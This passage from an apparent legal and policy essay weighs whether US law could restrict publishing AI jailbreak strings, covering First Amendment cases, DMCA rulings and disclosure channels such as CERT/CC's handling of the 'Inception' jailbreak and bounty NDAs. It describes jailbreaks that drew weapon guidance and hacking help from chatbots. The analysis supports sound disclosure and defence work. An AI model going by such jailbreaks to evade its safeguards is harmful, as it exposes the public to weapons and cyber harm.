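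If officials missed the deadline for grading a string, a temporary rule would have to lift the restriction automatically, which the Atomic Energy Act does not do. Officials with a backlog would be tempted to ask for extensions, as defence agencies have done with patent secrecy orders. Congress could forbid extensions without a completed test, but some dangerous strings would then become legal to publish because nobody had tested them in time.

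## Whether United States free-speech law would allow it

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", so a court might strike down restrictions on even a carefully defined category of jailbreaks. No American court appears to have ruled on whether the government can stop someone from publishing a jailbreak. The nearest cases concern newspapers, film censorship, DVD software and a manual for contract killers. The outcome would depend largely on whether a judge sees a jailbreak string as speech or as a tool.

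### Speech, tool or both

A jailbreak string may be readable prose, like the "Do Anything Now" prompt, or characters that mean nothing to a human reader. Either kind can appear in a research paper.

The closest guidance comes from *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, about a program that unlocks DVDs. The court held that computer code is speech if it conveys information a human can understand, even if it also instructs a machine. The judges compared code to a recipe, which is still speech even though following it requires an oven.

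A jailbreak in readable prose easily meets this standard, because a person can read it and learn something about how the model's safeguards fail. In a footnote, the judges even anticipated English text that works like a program. They observed that software could already turn English descriptions into code and called such descriptions "clearly protected".

Nonsense text is harder to classify, and a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether it is speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that if code is speech because it conveys information about itself, a padlock might be speech too, because handing someone a padlock shows how it works. The Second Circuit replied that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that humans can understand. A nonsense string doesn't, so it is more like the padlock. But a specialist might learn from it which patterns defeat a model, and the sentence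 "this text gets past that model" is ordinary speech even if the text is gibberish.

A research paper is plainly speech, but its author may still have no right to print the jailbreak string in it. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the DVD program with an article about it. He testified that "you have to show your evidence". The courts banned the program but not the article. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), sympathizes with Corley's point, because readers often doubt a general claim about a flaw until they see the code that exploits it. A jailbreak researcher could instead ask an independent tester to confirm the result, but readers would then have to trust the tester.

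The Second Circuit ruled against Corley even though it accepted that code is speech. It treated code as a tool as well, because a program runs at the click of a mouse, whereas a blueprint does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it. A jailbreak string also works for someone who pastes it without understanding it. A court that followed *Corley* would therefore probably treat a readable string as both speech and a tool, and then ask which of the two the law was aimed at.

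### The rule as a prior restraint

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern law of prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. According to MTSU's *Near v. Minnesota*, a county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, which had attacked the Minneapolis police chief. The Court struck the statute down, holding that the government can almost never stop publication in advance, even if it may punish the publisher later. It allowed exceptions, such as for publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops" in wartime.

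Forty years later, the Pentagon Papers case produced the test that lawyers now usually quote, under which a restraint in the name of national security is lawful only if publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. These words come from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart that only one other justice joined, though Mark and Scher cite the Court's own opinion for them. The Court itself said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden, so the exact standard is less settled than the quotation makes it seem.

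A third case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), deals with schemes that require permission to publish. The owner of a Baltimore cinema showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the scheme lacked safeguards against abuse. Mark and Scher draw on *Freedman* and later cases to list four things such a scheme needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusing permission.

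Government lawyers might deny that restricting jailbreaks from the moment they are found is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has defined the term as covering "administrative and judicial orders" issued before the speech takes place, and this rule would take effect without an order. The lawyers could compare it to a criminal law against threats, which punishes people after they speak. But nobody could publish a restricted jailbreak until an official released it, which makes the rule a licensing scheme. Mark and Scher support classifying AI research, yet they conclude that doing so would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

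The three cases give different results for a severe jailbreak and a mild one. Suppose the severe one is an unpatched string that gets a public model to give usable help with a biological weapon, and the mild one only makes a model swear.

| Test | Severe jailbreak | Mild jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| *Near*'s exceptional cases | Arguable: like a sailing date, the string is specific and useful to an attacker, but the example came from wartime | Not exceptional |
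| Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Irreparable if an attack succeeds; "direct" and "immediate" are doubtful because the attacker must still make the weapon | No such damage |
| *Freedman*'s safeguards | Officials could restrict the string briefly, but would then have to justify this in court | Officials would have to release the string promptly |

It would be easier to argue that a jailbreak for hacking threatens immediate damage. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards typically broke into a hardened company network in about 15 hours. But a company can usually recover from a break-in, while nobody can undo an epidemic. So the jailbreaks that most clearly threaten immediate damage often don't threaten irreparable damage, though an attack on a power grid in winter might cause both kinds of damage.

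The government would also need proof. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that a restraint on AI research would survive only with "hard evidence", and that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. AISI's results since then provide some of that evidence, at least for hacking. Testers can also run a particular jailbreak string and record what the model does, which is better evidence than Judge Warren had about Morland's article.

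Restricting a jailbreak from the moment it is found gives up this advantage because the restriction takes effect before anyone has tested anything. Under the law of prior restraint, people are presumed free to publish until the government proves serious harm. The rule reverses that presumption by barring publication until the government is satisfied there is no serious harm. This reversal is the rule's most serious legal weakness, and it applies to severe jailbreaks as well as mild ones.

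The rule as first stated also has almost none of *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials have no deadline, no judge reviews their decisions, and the finder has to wait for permission. The *Bernstein* panel struck down the encryption licensing rules partly for similar failings. *Freedman* also suggests that someone prosecuted for publishing a mild string, such as a prompt that made a chatbot swear, could challenge the whole scheme, even if officials would have released that string on request. A court could therefore strike down a broad rule in such a case.

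Congress could fix the procedure by, for instance, giving officials 14 days to assess a jailbreak string and then requiring them to persuade a judge to extend the ban or let the finder publish. Good procedure would not be enough to justify a longer ban, because the judge would still have to decide what harm justifies keeping the string secret.

### Controlling the string as a tool

The government would have a much easier case if it could treat the string as a burglar's tool. *Corley* concerned DeCSS, a 1999 program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. Hundreds of websites posted it, including Corley's, and eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans trafficking in technology "primarily designed" to get around the digital locks on copyrighted works. After a trial, a judge permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to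 it.

The Second Circuit upheld the ban after considering what the government was trying to control. A law that restricts speech because of what it communicates is content-based, and courts usually strike such laws down. A law that restricts speech for some other reason is content-neutral and faces a more lenient test, under which the government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. The judges found that the DMCA targeted only the program's ability to unlock DVDs. They compared this to banning skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some "happened to bear a slogan".

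A jailbreak string fits this reasoning well. It opens something that its owner has locked, it works for people who cannot explain why, and anyone can send copies around the world in seconds. Preventing a pandemic is also a weightier public interest than preventing film piracy. The court upheld the injunction even though DeCSS was already widely available, so a judge might not require proof that banning a string would keep it from every attacker. Since then, according to Mark and Scher, courts have often upheld controls on software because of what it does, including restrictions on files for making untraceable guns.

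But copying a film harms the studio in the same way whatever the film contains, whereas a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous because of the information in it. Mark and Scher think that even instructions for a biological weapon would count as speech when they come from a model. If so, banning the jailbreak string to stop people from learning such information looks like a restriction based on content. The comparison with DeCSS is stronger when a jailbroken model breaks into a network by itself, because the model's actions then cause the damage whether or not anyone reads its output.

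The law has also changed since *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit treated the government's purpose as the main test of whether a law was content-neutral. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that openly singles out speech by its subject is content-based, even if the government's motive is innocent. A statute that restricted every string with a certain effect on a model might still be neutral. But a workable definition would have to list biological weapons and cyberattacks, which would make the statute easier to call content-based. No court has decided how *Reed* applies to such a law.

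If the law is content-based, the government must show that it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a safety law could meet this standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But those teachers wanted to work directly with the groups, and the Court declined to say that Congress could ban independent speech that happened to help terrorists. Posting a jailbreak publicly is therefore unlike the teaching in *Holder*, though sending one to a designated group such as Boko Haram would resemble it.

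*Corley* also supports only the narrower form of the rule, which covers strings but not techniques. Volokh argues that, whatever the status of source code, a description of the method in ordinary language is dangerous "precisely because" it communicates to people, so officials cannot defend a ban on it as merely controlling a tool. Courts would therefore have to judge a rule that covered techniques as a restriction on speech.

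The treatment of links in the Corley case could help anyone drafting a statute. The trial judge worried that fear of liability would stop website owners from linking to pages that also had legitimate material. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the banned program was on the other site, knew it was illegal to offer, and created or kept the link in order to spread it. A similar test would protect a newspaper that linked to a forum discussion without knowing it contained a jailbreak. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on Corley's links but did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test that strict.

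### What the Copyright Office decided about AI research

The DMCA was not written with jailbreaks in mind, but researchers feared that companies might use it against people who test AI models. The law had worried researchers before. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reports that Edward Felten, a university professor, was threatened with liability if he presented his work on breaking the protection on digital music. The recording industry later said it did not want to sue him. Volokh reports that Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, withheld a paper on another protection system because he feared a lawsuit or prosecution.

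Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from the DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks. In the round that ended in 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, which includes testing models by attacking them. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited an open letter about legal fears, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, as evidence that those fears were discouraging research. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request.

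The Copyright Office recommended against a DMCA exemption for AI researchers, and the Librarian of Congress adopted its recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from the DMCA, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. For example, an exemption would not stop a company from closing a tester's account. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

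The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Copyright Office also said common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate the relevant section. An official told reporters that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

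The decision makes it harder to argue that the DMCA already bans jailbreak strings, although a court could disagree with the office. A developer would have to show that its safeguards control access to a copyrighted work, when their real purpose is to block dangerous answers. Even a successful petition would have done little for someone who wanted to publish a string, because these exemptions cover bypassing a lock but not the separate offence of trafficking in tools for doing so, which Corley committed.

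### Punishing publication afterwards

Congress could avoid the law of prior restraint by letting people publish and then prosecuting those who do harm, but the First Amendment would still limit what it could punish. Volokh uses the term "crime-facilitating speech" for any communication that makes a crime easier to commit, whether or not the speaker intends it to. As of 2004, the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted such speech (Stanford CIS, 2004), and it still has not settled when someone may publish instructions that help criminals.

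The best-known lower-court case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). The publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, faced a lawsuit over murders committed by a reader. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the suit. But to get an early ruling, the publisher had formally conceded that it intended to help criminals, a mistake few publishers would repeat. The lawsuit took the book off the market, but Volokh found eight copies online with quick searches. He observed that many such copies come from people who want only to fight censorship.

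Intent is also central to the federal law on bomb-making instructions, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). It punishes anyone who distributes information about making or using explosives intending that others use it for a violent crime, or who gives it to a particular person knowing that this person plans such a crime. A man who put bomb instructions on the web pleaded guilty under this law in 2002.

A similar law on jailbreaks would cover a person who sold a jailbreak to a ransomware gang, but not most of the people a secrecy rule is meant to stop, such as a researcher who wants credit, a hobbyist showing off or a critic trying to embarrass a developer. The Justice Department accepted this distinction for software flaws in 2003, when it asked an appeals court to overturn a man's conviction for revealing a security flaw. It conceded that prosecutors had not shown that he meant to help intruders rather than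 get the flaw fixed.

Congress could require only knowledge that criminals would probably use the string. Volokh thinks that would be far too broad as a general rule, because the authors of chemistry textbooks and crime reports also know that some readers may misuse them. He does not want to rely on intent either, since juries would often have to guess at it. He would instead allow the government to punish speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations:

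- when the speaker tells a few people who are likely to use the information for a crime;
- when the information has virtually no lawful use, as with other people's passwords;
- when it could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The ransomware sale clearly falls in the first group. A jailbreak string is harder to place in the second. It works rather like a password, but Volokh distinguishes passwords from security flaws, and a string has more in common with a flaw because developers can test their own models with it and researchers can use it to design defences. He also notes that someone can prove that a list of passwords has leaked by publishing the first few characters of each. Half a description of a flaw, he adds, proves very little, and the same would be true of half a jailbreak string.

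That leaves extraordinary harm, by which Volokh means tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. A string that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon might qualify, but most hacking jailbreaks would not. He also rejects any requirement that the crime be imminent, because instructions generally appeal to criminals who plan ahead. He points out that bomb-making advice is at least as dangerous months before the bombing as the day before. Prosecutors might therefore be able to punish the publication of a biological jailbreak even if a judge would have refused to block it because the attack was months away, though the string would already be public by then.

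### How far each side's best argument reaches

Supporters of restriction can draw heavily on Volokh, who would tentatively let the government ban people from publishing information on building nuclear or biological weapons, even if they never agreed to keep it secret. He would not make courts estimate the chance that someone will misuse the information, because nobody can do that well, and he expects that judges would allow such bans. If Congress restricted only strings that gave access to information on building such weapons, supporters could defend the law by combining his argument with *Corley*. They could argue that such a string works like a key and contributes less to public debate than Morland's article did, and that the ban would help prevent deaths on a scale that ordinary free-speech law was not designed for.

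The best argument that free-speech law would not allow the restriction is that nobody knows what an untested jailbreak string can do. Volokh's exception is for information that is extraordinarily dangerous, but restricting every string as soon as it is found would also cover strings that only might be. A string is also only indirectly connected to a weapon, since it explains nothing about pathogens and depends on a model that the developer can repair. It may also be the best proof that a company is selling a product with weak safeguards, at a time when Congress is deciding how to regulate such products. Volokh admits that bans like these require "more unchallenged trust of the government" than free-speech law normally does.

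This reply is persuasive against restricting jailbreaks from the moment they are found, but much less so against a short, court-supervised ban on a string that testers have shown to be catastrophic. A judge who had seen the test results could well uphold such a ban. The outcome would still be uncertain, because no appeals court has decided whether Congress may make privately created information secret from the moment it exists, and the Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects software or the text that language models produce for people.

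This is partly because officials avoid such cases. The *Progressive* case showed how much a lawsuit can reveal, and Mark and Scher report that agencies often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. Agencies could not discipline a student who found a jailbreak at home and had no security clearance to lose.

Congress would have to pass a law before the courts could test any of this. Existing emergency powers are a poor substitute. For example, the law behind most economic sanctions bars the president from controlling "informational materials", according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order. Mark and Scher add that the Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on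 a loosely worded law for decades, but an agency could not do that now.

A new statute would also need rules that keep up with the technology. Mark and Scher calculate that an agency can need up to 208 days to get approval for a standard set of questions to the public, which could include a form for reporting jailbreaks. They want Congress to waive such procedures and the usual public comment period for new rules, so that officials could update the definition of a severe jailbreak as models improve. But if the definition could change within weeks and without notice, finders would struggle to know what they were allowed to publish, and a court might decide that the rule lacked the clear standards a licensing scheme needs.

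## Ways to report a jailbreak without publishing it

A secrecy law that survived in court would still have to do more good than the private channels people already use to report jailbreaks to developers. Some of these channels require secrecy by contract, so they also give an idea of the drawbacks a secrecy law might have.

### How coordinated disclosure works

With an ordinary software flaw, coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

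1. The finder writes privately to the company that makes the product, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the flaw.
2. The engineers confirm the flaw and decide how serious it is.
3. The finder and the company agree on an embargo, commonly 45 to 90 days.
4. The company releases a fix.
5. The finder publishes an account of the flaw, and the company credits the finder.

If the company does nothing, the finder can publish when the embargo ends, which gives an outsider some influence over a large company. Restricting jailbreaks from the moment they are found would remove that influence, because only an official could release the jailbreak string. The finder could still announce that an unfixed jailbreak existed, but the company could dismiss the claim because nobody else would be allowed to check it.

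When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all and set one publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI, where the practice is much less developed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's 2024 paper *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* described the reporting of harm from AI systems as largely ad hoc.

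Jailbreaks also fit the sequence badly. Testing a safeguard requires asking for prohibited material, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a finder who reports a jailbreak is often admitting to a violation. The evidence can also be dangerous, because the most convincing proof of a biological jailbreak is the model's answer about biology. Repairs seldom have a clear end. A software company can announce that version 4.2 no longer has the flaw, but an AI developer can often say only that its classifier now blocks most attempts, and the problem may return in the next model.

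### One jailbreak, eight chatbots

In early 2025 a researcher named David Kuszmar reported a jailbreak he called Inception. Almost the same wording worked on eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, according to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It published that note on April 25, so Anthropic had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The note lists no notification date for Microsoft, although its Copilot was one of the eight chatbots.

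CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its own list shows a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek considered Inception a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the design of its system.

CERT/CC published a notice that outlined the method without including a complete prompt. The wider version of the restriction, which would cover techniques from the moment they are found, might have made that notice illegal, even though a federal cybersecurity agency sponsors CERT/CC's work.

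Inception was back in the news on December 5, 2026. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article, a researcher complained that Anthropic had not answered his reports and had marked the jailbreak "resolved", though the same prompts still worked on Claude a few days before the company's stock market debut in November. The article dates his account of the jailbreaks to July, when Kuszmar (2026) published *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. CERT/CC had already notified Anthropic about Inception in March 2025.

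Nobody else appears to have confirmed the new result, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The claim is plausible because the company has replaced its models several times since 2025, and a fix to one model does not automatically carry over to the next. Anthropic may also have given the jailbreak low priority. CERT/CC rated it low severity on its own but warned that the number of affected services raised the risk.

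If the researcher is right, Inception still had no lasting fix almost 19 months after publication, which weakens the argument that publicity forces developers to act. Secrecy would not have fixed it either. If universal jailbreaks were restricted from the moment they were found, he would have needed permission to give a journalist the prompts to try.

Publicity may work better for ordinary software flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that a security firm found dozens of flaws in software built around Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to other systems. Companies had fixed the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but had not yet fixed many of those it had reported privately. However, researchers often publish only once a fix is ready, so the fixes may have led to the publicity rather than the other way round.

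### What developers' own channels allow

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared how the leading developers take reports of jailbreaks in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organization tests models for developers. But they quote the companies' terms directly, and those terms differ greatly.

| Channel | Who may report | What the finder may publish | Who grades the report |
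|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without OpenAI's consent | OpenAI, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, by an unpublished standard |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |
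| Google's in-product reporting | Any user | No agreed terms | Google, with no promise to act |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No agreed terms | SpaceXAI, by an unpublished standard |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | An account of the flaw after an embargo | CERT/CC's analysts |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever formal programmes they have for reporting flaws. Those programmes accept reports of ordinary security problems, such as a way into another user's account. A person who finds a jailbreak in Google's model can click a thumbs-down button and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a legal complaint form, but neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works.

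SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One unanswered email does not show how the company treats every report, or even that nobody read this one. But a reporting channel is inadequate if the finder cannot tell whether the developer has understood such a serious warning.

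Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of the developers' own channels. It pays nothing, but finders sign no non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic launched it around the time Fable 5 returned after the export order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, not to any difference in risk. They may be right about the timing, but there is a reason to be stricter about biology, where the harm is harder to undo.

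In every developer's programme, the developer itself judges how serious a jailbreak of its model is. Companies advertise how long their models withstood attack, which gives them a reason to understate how serious a successful attack is. For example, the hacker whose Fable 5 jailbreak Anthropic rejected in June had no independent body to appeal to, though Anthropic may well have been right to reject it.

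### What the private secrecy costs

Under OpenAI's bounty terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". A participant who discovers a new weakness in safeguards therefore cannot write a paper about it without permission, even one that leaves out the prompt. OpenAI learns from the discovery, but academics and smaller companies may not.

These agreements also make it unclear whether a participant may warn anyone else. If someone in Anthropic's biology bounty finds a string that also works on Gemini, the terms don't clearly allow the participant to tell Google, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The agreements make no clear exception for telling a government either. The jailbreaks that work on the most models, which are most worth reporting widely, may therefore stay with one company.

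People who report a jailbreak outside a bounty programme could lose their account or be threatened with legal action, because they may have broken the developer's usage policy many times during testing. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but a promise tied to a programme that excludes jailbreaks may not protect someone who reports one.

Some people respond by not taking part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, were mostly critical. One wrote that the subject suited their interests but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These commenters are not a representative sample, and nobody has counted how many capable testers have stayed away. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers who do not want to sign post their findings on X instead. If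 so, strict secrecy for participants causes some of the open publication that a secrecy law would be meant to stop.

A statute would extend the first two of these drawbacks to people who have never signed anything. It could reduce the legal risk if Congress protected finders who reported promptly. It could also let them tell every affected developer, which would improve on the bounties. But it would still stop independent laboratories from freely exchanging working strings to test their defences, and many of them are too small to wait months for a permit.

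This makes the fifth premise hard to accept for a broad rule. The harm to research is real, though nobody has measured it, and an embargo already provides much of the benefit to defence. The premise is more plausible for a narrow rule that covers a few severe strings for a few weeks, because researchers can usually do without those strings for that long.

### Why companies want it

Posting a biological jailbreak before the fix is ready could help somebody cause terrible harm, and the agreements let the company act against a participant who does so. They also let the company pay people to attack its most sensitive safeguards without having to trust them completely. Anthropic has argued that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is dangerous, because a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

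There is a case for secrecy even after a fix. The string shows an attacker where the safeguard was weak, and a small change to it might defeat the repair. The original string might also still work on another company's model. These reasons justify withholding the string, and perhaps a detailed description of the technique, but not barring participants from saying that they found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May.

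The company's wish to protect its reputation better explains that part of the terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A participant might sign for the money, but the agreement does more harm when the company offers no other safe way to report a jailbreak.

Fear of lawsuits may also keep companies from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, a position it later retreated from. The testimony shows that concern, but not that any company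 ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

Google excludes jailbreaks because it expects repairs to be slow. But a company that expects slow repairs needs reports early, and it could accept them without promising to fix each one by a deadline.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that developers could make immediately. Non-disclosure agreements should let finders tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak. Companies should publish their grading standards in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and an independent expert should ideally hear appeals. If a company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Bounties should run all year instead of for a month or two.

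In the longer term, they want an independent organization to receive jailbreak reports. It would verify finders' identities, grade the reports by one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a reward from a fund the developers supply, help with publication, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

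A single organization that took reports for multiple developers would solve several problems with the present channels. For example, a finder whose string works on five models would file one report instead of five, and no single developer could suppress it. But developers would pay for the rewards, so they might gain influence over how reports are graded. Identity checks would deter some of the anonymous hobbyists whose reports are most likely to get lost. The organization would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would try to steal.

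Researchers have already built part of such a system. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented a paper by 34 specialists that called for legal protection for outside testers, standard reports and an organization to coordinate them. Longpre warned that this "can't just be a framework on paper" (quoted in Myers, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*).

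On July 1, 2026, Longpre and colleagues at several universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends one report to many recipients. The form lets finders request an embargo and give a timetable for disclosure (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). A flaw that affects many systems triggers CERT/CC's procedure for dealing with several companies at once. The designers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. They concluded that many flaws go unreported or never reach anyone who can fix them (*FLARE-AI*, lay summary).

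CERT/CC analysts review the reports they receive and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue public notices and standard identification numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was a demonstration at its release and delivered reports to only a few organizations. FLARE-AI also cannot make a developer reply. CERT/CC had already contacted the major developers about Inception, and most sent no statement.

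Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can also share information about jailbreaks with each other under an agreement the Forum brokered. If Anthropic passed on every serious bounty report this way, it would matter less that bounty participants cannot contact OpenAI themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish how much they use the arrangement. Until members do, outsiders cannot tell whether it works. Non-members such as DeepSeek would not receive the shared information.

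A newer industry alliance has drafted SAFE, a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, including misbehaviour by AI agents. The alliance would analyse the reports and notify the companies affected. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that more than 120 organizations had joined the alliance, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Without them, the alliance could warn an affected company, such as a bank, about a dangerous model more easily than it could get the model fixed.

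### When the government receives the reports

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and decide which patches should come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may take part voluntarily.

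That remit covers flaws that AI models find in other software, not flaws in a model's safeguards. The government could extend it to jailbreaks, since the same agencies would need to be involved and the companies would already be in contact with them. But the order sets no limit on how long officials may hold a flaw and does not require them to tell the public afterwards. The separate scheme for testing models before release provides for non-disclosure requirements, so the public might never hear about a jailbreak that government testers found that way.

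The NSA's involvement creates a conflict of interest, because a spy agency can benefit from leaving a flaw unrepaired. The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, a board drawn from several departments decides whether to disclose it or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military use. The board's 2017 charter favours disclosure. In a passage Anthropic quotes, the government says responsible disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

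A flaw kept secret can still leak and cause serious harm. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built an attack tool called EternalBlue around it. Somebody obtained the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

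It is also hard to check how well the board follows its policy. The government disclosed 39 flaws to manufacturers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not reveal how many it kept secret. The board's charter allows agencies to leave some flaws out of the process, for example because of an agreement with a foreign partner or a private supplier. The charter does not mention jailbreaks, so Congress would have to decide whether the board should consider them.

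### China's rules on software flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report to the ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, and they may not release tools made to exploit one. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization except the product's manufacturer.

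In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a flaw that Anthropic later used as an example in its severity scale. The engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed it promptly.

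Early reports give a government time to protect its own networks, but also time to attack others. In 2022 Microsoft reported that China-based hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the reporting rules were a likely reason. The timing fits, but those groups were becoming more skilled anyway, and outsiders cannot trace an attack to a particular report.

The Chinese rules are milder than restriction at birth in two ways. Their main limit on publication ends when the manufacturer provides a fix, whereas a restricted jailbreak would stay secret until an American official released it. They also let a researcher contact a foreign manufacturer directly. An American statute without that exception would prevent a researcher in Ohio from telling Mistral, a French company, that its model had the same weakness as ChatGPT.

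### What officials might do with a stock of jailbreaks

An American agency would gain little by hoarding jailbreaks of American models, because it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5. It would be more tempted to hoard a jailbreak of a foreign model. If a rival government used a closed model to handle documents or run equipment, a universal jailbreak might make the model reveal information or act against its operators, and the agency would want that jailbreak to keep working.

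The same jailbreak may also work on domestic models, though. Inception affected Chinese, French and American models, so an agency that kept it secret to use against DeepSeek would also have left ChatGPT and Claude vulnerable to it. The NSA faced the same choice with EternalBlue because its targets and American hospitals both ran Windows.

Officials could also use a stock of jailbreaks for defence. They could try each one on every new model, warn developers whose old flaws had returned and check whether a company had fixed the flaws it said it had. CAISI already tests models, and such a collection would make its tests harder to pass. But to get this benefit, officials would have to share the jailbreaks with developers and resist pressure from intelligence agencies to hold some back.

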